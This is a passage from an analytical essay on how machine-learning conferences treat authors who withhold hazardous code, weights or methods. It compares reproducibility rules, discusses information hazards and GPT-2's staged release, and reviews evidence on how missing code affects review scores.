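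NeurIPS does not say which of these clauses takes priority if they conflict. They often don't conflict, because the clause on access applies only to artifacts that authors choose to release, and a good description can satisfy the clause on reproducibility. A model under controlled access creates some tension, because its weights are among the things that auditors should have and are also what the safeguards withhold. Authors could resolve this by giving auditors more access than other users.

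The conflict is real when the description itself is hazardous. The reproducibility clause covers "any work submitted to NeurIPS" and has no exception for hazardous details. The clause on risky models covers how to release a model, not what to leave out of a paper. For security flaws, NeurIPS tells authors to follow the disclosure procedure of whoever owns the system. That usually means reporting the flaw and giving the owner time to fix it, which may delay a full description but does not permit authors to omit one permanently.

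The code's lack of an order of priority matters to authors because NeurIPS can reject work that violates the code and can revoke a paper's publication afterwards. Redacting a method departs from the code's wording on reproducibility, but printing it may fall short of the code's demands on safety and security. Staying silent about the danger doesn't avoid the problem, because NeurIPS gives a paper that fails to discuss the harmful uses of its method as an example of a clear ethics concern, which a reviewer can raise without consulting an ethics reviewer.

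A defender of the present rules could reply that people who have read the paper should decide, because no fixed ranking would suit both a slightly risky image generator and a recipe for a weapon. That is reasonable, but it means authors can't tell before they submit how the decision will go. ICLR's code of ethics has a similar pair of duties. It calls for "transparent and reproducible" methods and results, and has a separate part on avoiding harm.

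### How other conferences compare

The voluntary approach is standard across the field. NeurIPS only "strongly recommended" that authors share their code, even in its 2026 track for reproducibility papers. Other rules useful for comparison are those of ICLR for 2027, ICML for 2026, AISTATS (a conference on AI and statistics) for 2026, and ACL Rolling Review (a reviewing service for research on language processing). Another is *Reproducibility*, the guidance of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), whose 2026 page still carries the previous year's wording.

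| Rules | Is code required? | Is a reason required for withholding it? | Is safety named as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No, unless it is central to the contribution | Yes, in a sentence or two | No |
| ICLR 2027 | No | No | No, though an optional ethics statement can cover "potentially harmful insights" |
| ICML 2026 | No, but easy availability counts in decisions | No | No |
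| IJCAI 2026 | No | In effect, because reviewers can otherwise grade the results irreproducible | No; the examples are privacy, copyright, and proprietary code or data |
| AISTATS 2026 | No, unless the authors have promised it | Not in its guidance to authors | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | No | No, because no question covers code release | No |

ICML is the least accommodating of the six to authors who withhold code. It tells them that the "easy availability of code will be taken into account" in decisions, without saying how heavily, and does not offer to excuse those with a good reason. ICML's *Research Ethics* says that authors should discuss the risks of their work and, where feasible, propose ways to reduce them. Authors could describe withholding as one of those ways, but ICML does not mention it.

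IJCAI has thought most carefully about how much a reason for withholding code should count. Its reviewers grade a paper's results as convincing, credible or irreproducible. A paper without code can still get the top grade if the authors report "good reasons", such as proprietary data. But IJCAI's more detailed criteria for that grade expect the code to be accessible, so two reviewers could grade the same paper differently and both cite the rules. Reviewers may not use missing code as a key reason for rejection, and in return authors may not complain if reviewers find a thinly supported result unconvincing. At a minimum, IJCAI requires results to be reproducible "in principle", which for an algorithm means a description good enough for someone to write the code again. Authors can meet that standard without releasing code, but not if they have to redact the method.

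At AISTATS, authors who say in their paper or in replies to reviewers that they will release code or data face automatic rejection if it is not public by the camera-ready deadline. AISTATS's *Camera-Ready Paper Instructions* state more mildly that such a paper "may be excluded". The rule is easy to enforce and fits the voluntary view well, since authors remain free to decline without penalty. However, it is risky for anyone who promises release to please a reviewer and later realises that the code is dangerous. AISTATS does not repeat the rule in its list of questions and answers for the 2027 conference.

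AISTATS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) have reviewers judge whether a paper contains enough detail to reproduce its main experiments, but make looking at the code optional. ACL Rolling Review's checklist has no question about releasing code. It does require a justification for every "no", and ACL Rolling Review desk-rejects papers whose authors systematically leave answers unexplained. Like NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review mentions gated release as a way to reduce risk.

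The conferences also differ on whether authors can show hazardous code to reviewers without making it public. At ICLR, code that authors attach to a submission or link to in the paper becomes public, but once discussion opens they can post a link that only the paper's reviewers and area chairs can see. ICML publishes the supplementary files of accepted papers along with the original manuscript, so an author who attaches dangerous code agrees to its publication if the paper is accepted. NeurIPS holds reviewers to confidentiality and forbids them to enter submitted code into a language model that the conference has not approved. AISTATS requires reviewers to delete submitted code after the review.

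### Filling in the form for a hazardous model

In a hypothetical case, four university researchers train a language model to read a patch, a software update that fixes a security flaw, and write an attack on computers that have not yet installed it. The attacks work for 70 of 100 recent patches. The paper's contribution is the training method, which depends on an inexpensive way to produce training examples. The team is submitting to the NeurIPS main track and wants to withhold the weights, code and training examples.

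On item 5 the researchers answer "no" and explain that the code and data would let anyone attack unpatched computers. This is their safest answer. A reviewer may not reject the paper simply because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, and the "no" can count even if safety is not a listed reason. The reviewer still has to judge whether the justification is proper and whether the code is central. If the abstract offers the model as a tool for other researchers, a reviewer can fairly object that nobody can use it. The team can make the exception harder to apply by claiming a method and a measurement instead.

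Item 4 is difficult, and the team has three ways to approach it.

1. It can describe the whole method, including the trick, and answer "yes". The paper then meets the requirement for a new algorithm. But a capable group could rebuild the model from the description, so withholding the code would delay skilled attackers and stop only unskilled ones.
2. It can redact the trick and let researchers whom it has vetted query a hosted model. They could test the model on the same 100 patches and confirm the score. The team could then answer "yes" and point to the allowance for restricted access. A reviewer might object that the allowance is for papers that contribute a model, while this one contributes a training method that nobody can check from the model's answers.
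3. It can redact the trick and offer no access. The honest answer is then "no", and the team has very little protection. NeurIPS has told authors to expect a poor reception, and the paper lacks the avenue for reproduction that every submission must have.

The hosted model also creates a problem during review. Any link in a submission must let reviewers browse anonymously, but vetting requires identifying the user. The team would have to either give reviewers a link that bypasses vetting, which anyone who obtained it could use, or ask them to judge the paper without trying the model.

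The team answers "yes" to item 11 and explains that it keeps the weights private, vets users and logs their queries. "N/A" would be wrong because the paper plainly poses a risk. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, so the answer should not count against the paper. Reviewers still decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and item 11 does not require them to excuse a gap under item 4 that the authors left for safety reasons.

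The area chair has to weigh a paper that follows the rule on code but may not follow the one on reproducibility (item 4). If the team has described its method in full, a reviewer who wants to reject the paper must find some other fault. If the team has withheld a key technique, the reviewer can cite item 4.

The team's prospects would be different at other conferences. An IJCAI reviewer could give the fully described version the top grade if the team had a good reason for withholding the code, but would probably call the redacted version irreproducible. ICML reviewers could count the missing code against either version, whatever reason the team gave.

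## The case for protecting authors who withhold hazardous details

At most of these conferences, the four researchers with the patch-reading model would have a better chance of acceptance if they published the trick that makes the attacks cheap to produce. People who want reviewers to excuse authors for withholding such details think conferences should not reward disclosing them. They would still expect the authors to support their claims in some other way.

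### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the risk that spreading true information will hurt people or help someone hurt them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard (*Information Hazards*, 2011), and several of his categories apply to research papers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a reader with the right training can use without the details. An attention hazard arises when a writer singles out one dangerous possibility among many already in print, so that an attacker doesn't have to search for it.

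Withholding code or weights lowers the risk a paper creates but doesn't remove it, because it deals mainly with the data hazard, the risk that comes from specific details. If a paper reports a cheap way to strip a chatbot's safeguards, readers learn that one exists, even if the authors redact every step. Bostrom points out that such a demonstration alone can make it more likely that someone else will repeat the feat.

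Authors also cannot take back what they have released. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) call this the "access ratchet" in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, which covers programs that generate or alter images, video, speech and text. In their account, lasting misuse happens only after an attacker learns that a capability exists, turns it into a working tool and finds it worthwhile. Each stage is much easier to prevent than to reverse. One example is Face2Face, which changes a person's facial expressions in a video in real time. Its developers did not share the code, and three years later nobody had made it into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone also mention the competition for engineers, so the missing code may not fully explain this.

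Copies of released code spread quickly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow examined GitHub repositories that accompany recent security papers and found that other users had forked 71.1% of them, or copied them to their own accounts. Those copies remain if an author deletes the original, whereas an author who withholds code can still release it later. When the danger is uncertain, it makes sense to prefer the reversible choice, though other researchers cannot check or extend the work while they wait.

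This caution benefits the public but puts the author at a disadvantage. Researchers fear that drawing attention to the risks of their work could lead to lost funding, rejection on ethical grounds, a public backlash, or a delay in which a rival publishes first, according to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Authors who withhold their code also give up the citations and goodwill that released code may bring.

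Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance with its code and a 20% chance without it, and that withholding the code removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious attack. The authors' chance of acceptance falls by ten percentage points, which may keep a doctoral student from getting a job, while they gain only the same tiny amount of safety as everybody else. These numbers are invented, but the mismatch between the authors' loss and gain would remain with any plausible ones.

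A conference that rewards authors for releasing material but not for withholding hazardous details adds to this pressure. Careful authors suffer most, because those who never think about misuse release everything and lose nothing. Authors can also protect themselves by not mentioning the danger, and the Partnership on AI expects some to do so if disclosing risks can get their papers rejected.

Under this argument, reviewers would only have to stop treating the omission of hazardous details as a fault in itself. They could still reject a redacted paper if its evidence is too thin, as they would any other paper.

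The argument also assumes that withholding details reduces harm overall. This is its weakest step, because people who build defences read the same papers as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that determine which group gains more from publication. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

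### Proposals for conferences and journals

The Partnership on AI makes the most specific requests. It addresses two of its six recommendations to conferences and journals and divides the work between two groups.

Ordinary reviewers would judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences of their research, much as they now judge whether authors know the earlier literature. They would expect authors to give this more thought for a breakthrough than for a small improvement. They would not decide whether the research is too dangerous to publish.

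A separate panel from several disciplines would consider that question for papers that are good enough to accept but have been flagged as a significant risk, and would look for a way to publish them in some form. The Partnership on AI suggests redacting parts of the work, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. It warns the panel against relying solely on the risks that authors describe, since that would penalize them for being frank. It also suggests that authors could describe possible misuse in full to the reviewers and redact some of that description before publication, so that the paper does not guide attackers.

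Under this scheme, redaction is a way to get a good paper published, whereas under most current rules it is a defect that authors have to excuse. But the scheme only helps papers that "otherwise meet the bar for acceptance", and if authors redact the method before submitting, their paper may miss that bar as a result. The Partnership on AI does not tell ordinary reviewers how to score such a paper.

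It acknowledges that reviewers already have too much to do, that few of them can assess misuse, and that a slow panel would frustrate researchers in a fast-moving field. It proposes a database of outside experts and suggests that researchers consider an advisory body like the one advising the US government on risky biology. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which held two public meetings with the Partnership on AI in May 2020, had asked publishers for smaller changes, including extra pages and compulsory statements on broader impact.

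Ovadya and Whittlestone would like the major conferences to have regular workshops on release and the field to encourage authors to assess the effects of their work, though they say they are not arguing for any specific approach. They would leave much of the rest to new institutions that could assess risks and vet people who ask for access. In 2019, researchers vetted such people themselves, often by searching their names on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that better procedures might increase openness, because organisations without any procedure were simply withholding results.

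Shevlane and Dafoe want AI researchers to develop their own disclosure policy instead of borrowing one from computer security, but they make no specific request of conferences. Bostrom does not discuss policy, and he writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. None of them proposes a rule forbidding reviewers to mark a paper down for omitting hazardous details. Such a rule extends their arguments, and its supporters have to defend it on its own merits.

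Among the rules in force for 2026, the USENIX Security exception comes closest to what the Partnership on AI recommended, although the paper's own reviewers, rather than a separate panel, judge the reason for withholding. NeurIPS has separate ethics reviewers but has not asked them to work out how a dangerous paper could be published safely.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The dispute reached machine learning in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could write several paragraphs of convincing prose, though it often took a few attempts. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It released a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating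 text with it.

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the matter. Because OpenAI published on its own website, no conference had to decide how to treat the omissions.

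In May the company settled on what it called staged release. It published successively larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, and gave selected partners early access to the bigger models.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others were doing |
|---|---|---|
| February | Model with 124 million weights | |
| May | Model with 355 million weights, and sample texts from all four sizes | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model, and at first withheld its large versions |
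| August | Model with 774 million weights | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights |
| November | Full model with 1.5 billion weights, and code | Other groups had released larger models since August |

Many researchers objected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, left open whether withholding was right but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The second defended the decision, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider how people might misuse released models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for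 release because its author felt that side had not yet had much thoughtful input, but the author did not claim to know what OpenAI should have done.

Other researchers objected by rebuilding the model. Soon after the August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did the work, using about $50,000 of computing that Google provided. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the standard tests. Connor Leahy, who describes a separate attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, decided not to release the result. He explained in an *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy could save somebody some of the computing needed to build a better one.

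OpenAI and its partners meanwhile studied how people might misuse GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better samples. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained the model further on the writings of four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy, and got it to produce propaganda for each. By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

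GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth a criminal's time, which would explain the lack of known misuse better than the staged release does. The model with 774 million weights had been public since August, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's, at 6.72 out of 10 against 6.91. If the full model was dangerous enough to withhold, the slightly weaker one should have caused at least some trouble. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent. Still, three months is a short trial, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

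GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that withholding prevents misuse. It does show that a company can hold a model back for nine months while letting outsiders study it, then release it, and that some other groups will voluntarily do something similar. The fears about machine-written text may also have been sound but early. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019, looking back on that period and making the point that a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

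### Whether others soon rebuild it

The Brown students wanted to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile because anyone determined could make a copy. They made one in about half a year. In 2024, Willison put the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20, about 1/2,500 of the students' estimate. AI agents that rebuild methods from published papers will presumably further shorten the time it takes to copy withheld work.

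One reply is that a delay can be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare. OpenAI's partners used the time to study detection and propaganda. But a delay helps only if defenders can do something useful with it, and nine months, though plenty of time to repair software, is very little time to teach the public to distrust what it reads.

Another reply is that attackers differ in skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A government's disinformation office can perhaps build its own language model, so withholding one barely affects it, but a small gang of fraudsters can't build one. People who call withholding futile tend to have the most capable attacker in mind, and Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider attackers as a whole. Yet a single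 skilled group can equip everybody else by publishing its copy, as the Brown students did.

Shevlane and Dafoe also think that authors should ignore the likelihood that somebody else will publish. If every author published because somebody else probably would, nothing would be withheld. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

Withholding a method is hard for an individual author if a rival is going to publish it next month, because the author gives up credit and protects people for a month at most. But a conference sets rules for thousands of papers at once, so its choice covers a good part of the field. The objection about rivals is therefore an argument against leaving the decision to each author, and to some extent an argument for a common rule.

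A common rule would still leave out companies and anyone who posts work online without submitting it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "defector problem", in which people outside an agreement gain an advantage by ignoring it. They also describe a "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of work become dangerous together. GPT-2 is a mild example. The Brown students built their copy by modifying the code for Grover, whose developers had published that code while still giving the larger weights only to people who asked. OpenAI achieved less by withholding its training code because another group had released similar code.

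### Safety as a cover for commercial secrecy

A company that spends millions on a model has an obvious reason to keep it from competitors, and calling the model too dangerous to release sounds better than calling it too valuable. The Partnership on AI, which has such companies among its members, concedes that it is difficult to tell real worries about harm from attempts to protect intellectual property. Bostrom warns more generally that policies restricting information have often served special interests. His catalogue of information hazards includes the risk that a firm's secrets will reach a competitor, so an author who cites "information hazards" still hasn't specified who would be harmed.

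Authors who withhold details for safety would hold back only the dangerous part, let some outsiders examine it and say what would lead them to release it. Reviewers can check whether they did. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-2. It shared the large models with outside researchers, promised to discuss its strategy again after six months and eventually released the full weights. This makes its safety explanation more believable, though a company could take the same steps and still profit from the delay.

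A conference mainly needs to know whether the withheld material is hazardous, so motives may be the wrong thing to judge. A method can be both valuable and dangerous, and it is no less dangerous if the company also gains from secrecy. Someone who sees the material in confidence can often judge the hazard without knowing the authors' motives.

The more protection a conference gives authors who withhold details for safety reasons, the more closely someone has to check those reasons. Authors in the NeurIPS main track may already withhold code because it is proprietary, so a company gains little by pretending that its reason is safety. It would have a motive to pretend if a conference protected safety reasons more strongly than commercial ones. A conference that will not check such claims probably should not offer much more protection than NeurIPS does now.

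As a modest aid, the Partnership on AI suggests that authors state their funding more explicitly and report any changes their company made to the paper. It admits that nobody has worked out how to enforce this. These disclosures would not settle every case either, since many university researchers also work for technology companies.

### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

Experience in computer security favours publishing a flaw once the program's maker has had time to respond. Grover's makers used similar reasoning for AI. To study how to catch fake news, they built a program that writes it, and they argued that attackers could easily build their own. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were harmless. When his own team published one, he accepted that they carried dangers and argued that this was a reason for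 openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this works for software and may not work elsewhere. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it usually removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet. They contrast software flaws with a weakness in mechanical locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths were furious, but the researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal.

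Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software. They cite a case in which criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that. A program might detect fake voices, but a telephone company would have to monitor ordinary calls to use it, and would sometimes mistake real callers for fake ones.

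The work on GPT-2 bears out their doubts about detection. In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, while existing detectors had accuracies in the low to mid 90s. Its own detector later caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. Releasing the detector also meant that attackers could practise against it.

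Defenders did gain something from the full release. OpenAI found that detectors were more accurate when trained on the output of larger models, and it said it published the full weights in November to help with detection. But in May it had already released about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, which other researchers could use to train detectors without having the model itself. Authors can often release something similar that helps defenders much more than attackers.

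Whether publishing hazardous details helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether a defence exists and who can put it in place. If a jailbreak works on a chatbot that one company runs, the authors can tell that company privately and get most of the benefit of disclosure without publishing the method. If it works on a model whose weights are public, no company can fix the copies already in circulation, and every user is both a possible defender and a possible attacker. For a method of making a virus more dangerous, there may be no defence at all. Withholding details does defenders little harm in the chatbot and virus cases, but the public-weights case is much harder to judge.

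Shevlane and Dafoe present a framework with examples but no measurements, and they describe their analysis as preliminary. They also leave out the benefits of publication for science and the economy. Bostrom adds that the habit of telling the truth openly is fragile and could weaken if scholars grow used to making exceptions, a harm that is harder to measure. For this reason, a rule that protects withholding would have to stay narrow, even if every exception looked sensible on its own.

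### What authors withhold, and whom it stops

Weights, code, data and text are useful to different people, so withholding each one gives a different amount of protection. Shevlane and Dafoe compare a paper's scientific insight with its code and weights, and the same reasoning applies to data.

| Withheld | People it stops | How long it is likely to work | What other researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
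| Weights | Those who cannot afford to train the model | Until training becomes cheap or somebody releases a copy | The chance to test the model directly |
| Code | Those who cannot write it from the paper | Until somebody posts a new implementation | Reruns, and the chance to find bugs |
| Data | Those who cannot collect it again | Briefly for web pages, perhaps for years for laboratory results | Checks for leakage, and reuse |
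| The recipe in the text | Nearly everyone who could not discover it alone | Until somebody discovers it independently | Any way to rebuild the result from the paper |

Withholding the weights of an expensive model is worthwhile because most people can't afford to train their own, at least for a while. Other researchers can still learn from the paper, and its authors may be able to run the model for them.

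Whether others can reconstruct withheld data depends largely on where it came from. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's dataset but explained that it consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The Brown students collected such pages themselves, and although they could not tell whether they had filtered them in the same way, it made little difference to their results. Nobody could reconstruct a set of measurements from experiments on dangerous viruses this way.

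Withholding code mostly stops unskilled attackers, but that can still be worthwhile because there are many of them and some act on a whim.

Rani and Rossow studied a separate risk, code that is dangerous by accident. They collected 1,388 artifacts containing code from papers at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. Scanning programs flagged 132,431 possible weaknesses in these artifacts. Rani and Rossow reviewed some of the findings and judged 44.80% of those they reviewed relevant to security. An earlier version of the study, *On the Security of Research Artifacts*, covered 509 artifacts and gave a figure of 41.60%, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). Both percentages are shares of the reviewed findings, not of all artifacts.

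Such code endangers the people who run it. In one artifact, a tool for identifying software versions passed whatever address the user typed straight to the computer's command line. This was harmless in the authors' laboratory, but if someone built the tool into a public website, a visitor could use it to run commands on the server. The authors can remove this danger by fixing the code. When a finding is hazardous, the code works as intended and the victims are people other than those who run it, so better programming would not help. Rani and Rossow propose an automated check, built on a language model, to accompany artifact evaluation. It could catch the faulty tool but might raise no warnings about a well-written jailbreak.

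Leaving key steps of the method out of the text protects the public most, because it is the only omission that also hinders skilled attackers. It also harms science the most. Current rules are roughly the reverse of what would best protect the public, since NeurIPS is lenient about missing code and strict about an incomplete description. An author whose method really is dangerous therefore gets the most protection for withholding code, which does the least to keep the public safe.

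## How reviewers treat papers that release less

Rejecting a paper simply because its code is missing goes against NeurIPS guidance, but a reviewer can take a point off for the missing code without going against it. The conference rejects about three in four submissions, so one point can matter. Authors who withhold hazardous details may therefore be at a disadvantage in review even when the rules allow it.

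### How a paper loses points when nobody breaks a rule

For 2026, NeurIPS describes the overall scores that reviewers can give a main-track paper as follows:

| Score | Wording on reproducibility and resources | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| 6, strong accept | "Exceptionally strong" | Technically flawless, groundbreaking impact, no unaddressed ethical considerations |
| 5, accept | "Good-to-excellent" | Technically solid, high potential value or wide impact, no unaddressed ethical considerations |
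| 4, borderline accept | None | Technically solid; the reasons to accept outweigh faults such as limited evaluation |
| 3, borderline reject | None | Technically solid; faults such as limited evaluation outweigh the reasons to accept |
| 2, reject | "Inadequate reproducibility" is part of the example | Technical flaws, weak evaluation, incompletely addressed ethical considerations |
| 1, strong reject | None | Well-known results or unaddressed ethical considerations |

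NeurIPS does not define "resources" on the form. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests language models as reviewers and sorts the criteria of several conferences and journals by subject. It puts this wording under the availability of code, data or artifacts, and a human reviewer could easily read it the same way.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a paper is solid and important and would normally give it a 5, but the authors have withheld the code and weights. A 5 calls for good-to-excellent resources, and this paper offers none, so the reviewer gives it a 4. This follows the guidance that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection, because a 4 is still a vote to accept. But if the other reviewers reason the same way, the paper gets only 4s and competes for the last places in the programme. A 2 is harder to justify, because the NeurIPS example of a 2 joins its faults with "and". A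 strict reader would therefore want to see several of them, though it is only an example.

Some of the guidance favours authors who release less. NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward candour about harm and tells area chairs to look at the comments more than the scores. Both top scores require a paper to have no unaddressed ethical considerations, so authors who release a dangerous model without safeguards can lose points too. But a reviewer can praise the authors' candour and still mark them down for reproducibility.

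NeurIPS handles doubts about ethics more cautiously than doubts about reproducibility. It asks reviewers not to lower a score for an ethical concern if they are also sending the paper to ethics review, which lets the ethics reviewers look first. It has no similar arrangement for reviewers who doubt that the danger justifies withholding the code, so they can lower the score themselves.

Lost points matter most to papers near the borderline. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) recorded the scores of about 19,000 ICLR papers before and after the authors replied to reviewers. Most reviewers kept their scores, and the most common change was from 5 to 6 on a scale that runs to 10. Even so, nearly 20% of the papers that had ranked in the top 30%, roughly the share of submissions ICLR accepts, dropped out of that group.

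The tone of the comments seems to matter as well. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon et al., 2025) reports that among ICLR papers with an average score between 5 and 6, 35.4% of those with mostly positive comments were accepted, compared with 18.8% of those with mostly negative ones. Negative comments usually reflect real faults, so tone may explain only part of the difference.

Luck also plays a large part in review. Pineau and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2014 in which two groups independently reviewed the same tenth of submissions. The groups disagreed about 57% of the papers on the accepted list. A penalty of a fraction of a point could easily exist without any one paper's author being able to see it.

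### What reviewers do with code

Reviewers often want code, but many don't look at it when they have it. Pineau and colleagues surveyed the NeurIPS 2019 reviewers at the end of the review period. In 5,298 replies, the reviewer said that the authors had provided code. The reviewer had looked at it in 2,255 of these cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). In 3,881 replies about papers without code, the reviewer wished it had been available. The survey summary omits the total number of replies about such papers, so one can't tell what share of reviewers wanted the missing code. Those who wanted it also did not necessarily lower the paper's score.

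Raff (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, says that reviewers often take the presence of code as a sign that a result is reproducible. He thinks this is a mistake and opposes forcing authors to submit code, partly because he believes that available code did not improve, or even delayed, the understanding of some well-known methods. If he is right about reviewers, a paper that withholds code will often seem less trustworthy than one that releases it, even if nobody has checked the released code.

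Hicsonmez and colleagues report that reviewers sometimes count a promise of code in a paper's favour, although it is easy to find repositories that still contain only the words "code coming soon" a year later. This can favour careless authors who make the promise and forget it over authors who cannot honestly make it because they never intend to release a hazardous program. Hicsonmez and colleagues also know researchers who refuse to compare their own methods with any paper that lacks code, so the disadvantage may continue after publication.

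Missing code is a common enough complaint in reviews that *Beyond Rating* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reviews, uses "Code is not provided" as a standard example in its category for reproducibility criticisms. The example doesn't show how much the complaint lowers a paper's score.

ICML has been more open than NeurIPS about giving weight to code. Its 2019 call for papers, which Pineau and colleagues quote, already included the rule that easy availability of code counts in decisions. The programme chairs, Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov, described code in *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy* as additional evidence that could make results more credible or clear up something the paper left unclear. They expected good papers with credible results to be accepted without code, and promised more visibility to papers that came with it.

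On this account, reviewers do not mark papers down for withholding code, but they do mark some papers up for supplying it. Papers that withhold code are still at a disadvantage, because all the papers compete for a limited number of places.

ICML surveyed its area chairs to find out how much weight they had given to code. One area chair, who wrote the post *ICML 2019 encouraged code submission. That is great!* (2019) when the survey arrived, thought some form of reproducibility was important "absent a compelling reason not to submit code". The post gives no examples of compelling reasons. A serious risk of misuse would presumably count, though another area chair might disagree.

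### Scores and acceptance rates

The survey of reviewers shows what they wanted. Finding out whether missing code affects a paper's outcome requires comparing the scores or decisions of papers with and without code.

At NeurIPS 2019, papers whose authors said on the checklist that they had provided code received higher scores. Pineau and colleagues report a p-value below 1e-8, which means that if code and scores were unrelated, an association this strong would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tries. They do not report how much higher the scores were, and with 6,743 submissions, even a small difference produces a tiny p-value. If 40% of the papers had code, as the authors' answers suggest, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the conference's ten-point scale, a gap of about 0.2 points would be enough to reach 1e-8 in a simple comparison of the two groups. The actual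 gap could be larger.

The most detailed study covers natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. For *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge obtained anonymous checklists and acceptance decisions for 10,405 submissions to four conferences held in 2020 and 2021. For two of the conferences, they also had the reviewers' scores, including a rating from 1 to 5 of whether other researchers could reproduce or verify the results.

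Authors claimed to link to code in 46% of the submissions. Reviewers rated the reproducibility of these papers 0.30 points higher than that of papers whose authors answered "no", a difference of about 8% and the largest for any item on the checklist. Yet Magnusson and colleagues found that acceptance rates were nearly the same with and without code, partly because the acceptance rate rose much more slowly with the reproducibility rating than with the reviewers' overall recommendation. Reviewers noticed when code was missing but apparently gave it little weight when deciding whether to recommend a paper.

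For ICML 2019, the gap in acceptance appears to be wider. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from its programme chairs, according to which 36% of submissions and 43% of accepted papers had code at submission. ICML accepted 22.6% of all submissions that year, and from these three figures one can work out the acceptance rate of each group. The same calculation works for the NLP conferences, where 47.5% of accepted papers had a link to code and the overall acceptance rate was 39.4%:

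| Conferences | Submissions with code | Acceptance rate with code | Acceptance rate without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2019 | 36% | About 27% | About 20% |
| Four NLP conferences, 2020–2021 | 46% | About 41% | About 38% |

ICML had announced that code would count, which could explain the larger gap there if its area chairs acted on the announcement. But two data points from different fields are weak evidence for that explanation. The NLP rates are higher overall because they include papers for Findings, a companion publication for work that narrowly misses the main programme.

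The NLP figures also contain errors. They come from what authors ticked, and some ticked "yes" because they planned to release the code later. If reviewers couldn't see any code for many of the papers counted as having it, the comparison would understate any effect of making code available to reviewers.

Withholding data may matter more when the authors also say little about it. Magnusson and colleagues found that in about 9% of papers with new data, the authors neither shared the data nor described how they had collected it. These papers had an acceptance rate of 28.9%, around ten percentage points below the average. However, papers with new data did worse than others even when their authors described the collection, so the missing data cannot account for the whole difference.

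Such numbers easily mislead, as a study of preprints (papers posted online before or without formal review) shows. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found 5,319 computer science preprints with open code and reports that 79.7% of them later appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. It calls this strong evidence of a correlation and advises authors to provide code. But many authors publish their code only after a conference accepts the paper, as NeurIPS and ICML both expect, and in those cases the acceptance led to the release.

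### Why the gap may not be a penalty

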